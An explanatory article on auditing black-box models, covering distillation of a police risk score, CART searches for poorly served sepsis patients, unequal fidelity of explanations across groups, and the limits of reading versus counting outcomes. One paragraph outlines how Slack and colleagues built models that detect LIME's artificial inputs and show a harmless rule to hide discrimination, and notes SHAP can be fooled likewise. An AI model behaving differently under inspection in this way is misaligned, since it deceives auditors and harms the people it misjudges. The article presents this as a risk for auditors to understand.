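In another version of the paper, Tan, Caruana and colleagues copied a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The public data contained 16 variables, and the police said the score used eight of them. The copy gave almost no weight to the other eight. Distillation can help outsiders check an organisation's account of its own model, at least when the unused variables don't correlate strongly with something missing from the data.

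### Searching for badly served patients with CART

Most audits compare groups chosen beforehand and can miss others. Amsterdam checked Smart Check by nationality but not for full-time parents. A decision tree can search for groups that nobody chose. The auditor records how well the black box performed for each person, then trains a decision tree with CART to predict that performance from the person's characteristics. The leaf with the worst average performance identifies a badly served group, and the few conditions leading to that leaf describe who is in it.

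*Detecting algorithmic bias in medical-AI models using trees* (Smith, Holder and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, up to six hours before it begins. The model consists of boosted trees trained on intensive-care records from Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta. Its hourly predictions were right 83% of the time on new patients. Smith and colleagues then audited only the patients who developed sepsis, 575 of the 3,910 cases in the test data.

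The worst group was patients on ventilators who were under 37 and had more than two other conditions. The model was right in 19% of their hours on average, with a 90% interval from 1% to 71%. CART did not use race, gender or insurance to define this group, though all three were available. Comparing average accuracy by race would probably not have revealed this group's low accuracy.

"Worst served" may be the wrong description, though. Judging by the performance figures, only about one hour in a thousand in the full test data was labelled as sepsis, so accuracy mostly measures how often the model raises a false alarm. All of the audited patients later developed sepsis, so some of the false alarms for young ventilated patients may have been warnings that came more than six hours early. An auditor who measured missed cases instead might have found a different group.

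CART's instability and its tendency to fit chance patterns are a problem here too. Tan and colleagues avoided decision trees because an unstable tree could make a model look biased when it isn't. Smith and colleagues showed that CART can find regions of poor performance planted in artificial data. But performance was at most 0.6 in those regions and at least 0.8 elsewhere, a clearer contrast than real patient data are likely to show. Before acting on such a result, a hospital should check the group using patients who weren't included in the search.

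### Explanations that are worse for some groups

Many organisations explain a black box one decision at a time. Rudin objects that such explanations are sometimes wrong, and they can be wrong more often for one group than another. Suppose a lender's explanations match its black box for 90% of applicants. If a minority makes up a tenth of applicants, they could match for 92% of the majority and only 72% of the minority.

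In 2022, Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues tested four popular explanation methods on data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice. They found that fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches the model, differed significantly between groups. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) also conclude that explanations can be worse for minorities. A refused applicant from such a group is therefore more likely to try to fix something that had little to do with the refusal.

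An organisation can also deliberately make an explanation misleading. LIME, a common method, explains a decision by slightly changing the applicant's details many times, recording the model's predictions, and fitting a simple formula to them. Many of the altered applicants look unlike any real person. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues took advantage of this to build models that discriminate against real applicants but switch to a harmless rule when the input looks artificial, so LIME mostly describes the harmless rule. They could deceive SHAP, the method that many lenders use, in a similar way.

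Deception of this kind doesn't fool an auditor who counts decisions about real people. Other problems are invisible in the decisions. In an example from Popoola and Sheppard, two applicants who are identical except for their group both get a loan, but the model penalises debt more heavily for one and rewards income more generously for the other. Popoola and Sheppard propose that explanations should have the same distribution for people with the same relevant details, whatever their group:

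P(explanation | relevant details, group A) = P(explanation | relevant details, group B)

They also argue that post hoc methods can never certify that a model meets this standard, because an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs needs further assumptions to establish what caused a decision. With a points table, a reader can check whether debt lowers both groups' scores by the same number of points.

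### Faults that only reading or only counting can find

Smart Check's bias was found only when the city counted wrong flags by group. Comparing the pneumonia model's predictions with recorded deaths would not reveal its flaw, but a doctor who looked at its asthma term would find it. Suppose 1,000 patients with asthma went to intensive care and 50 died, but 200 would have died at home. A model that gives such patients a 5% risk matches the records perfectly. An auditor who tested its accuracy separately for people with asthma would therefore find nothing wrong, and neither would one who compared a distilled copy with recorded deaths.

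| Fault | Reading the model | Counting outcomes by group |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma seems to lower risk because of past treatment | Finds it, if the reader knows medicine | Misses it |
| A loan model treats identical men and women differently | Finds it | Can miss it if other differences offset it |
| A welfare model wrongly flags more foreigners through proxies | Usually misses it | Finds it |
| Health costs stand in for illness | Misses it unless someone questions the label | Finds it only with a separate measure of illness |
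| A bias reverses after launch | Misses it | Finds it, if the office keeps counting |

An outsider can read a published formula without seeing anyone's records and before the model has affected any applicant. Counting outcomes by group works for any type of model, but it requires data on each person's outcome and group.

Neither method settles what counts as a fault, because that depends on how the model is used. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana notes that the unedited pneumonia model suits a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care. The asthma term is therefore correct for the insurer but dangerous for the hospital, even though the model's measured accuracy is the same for both.
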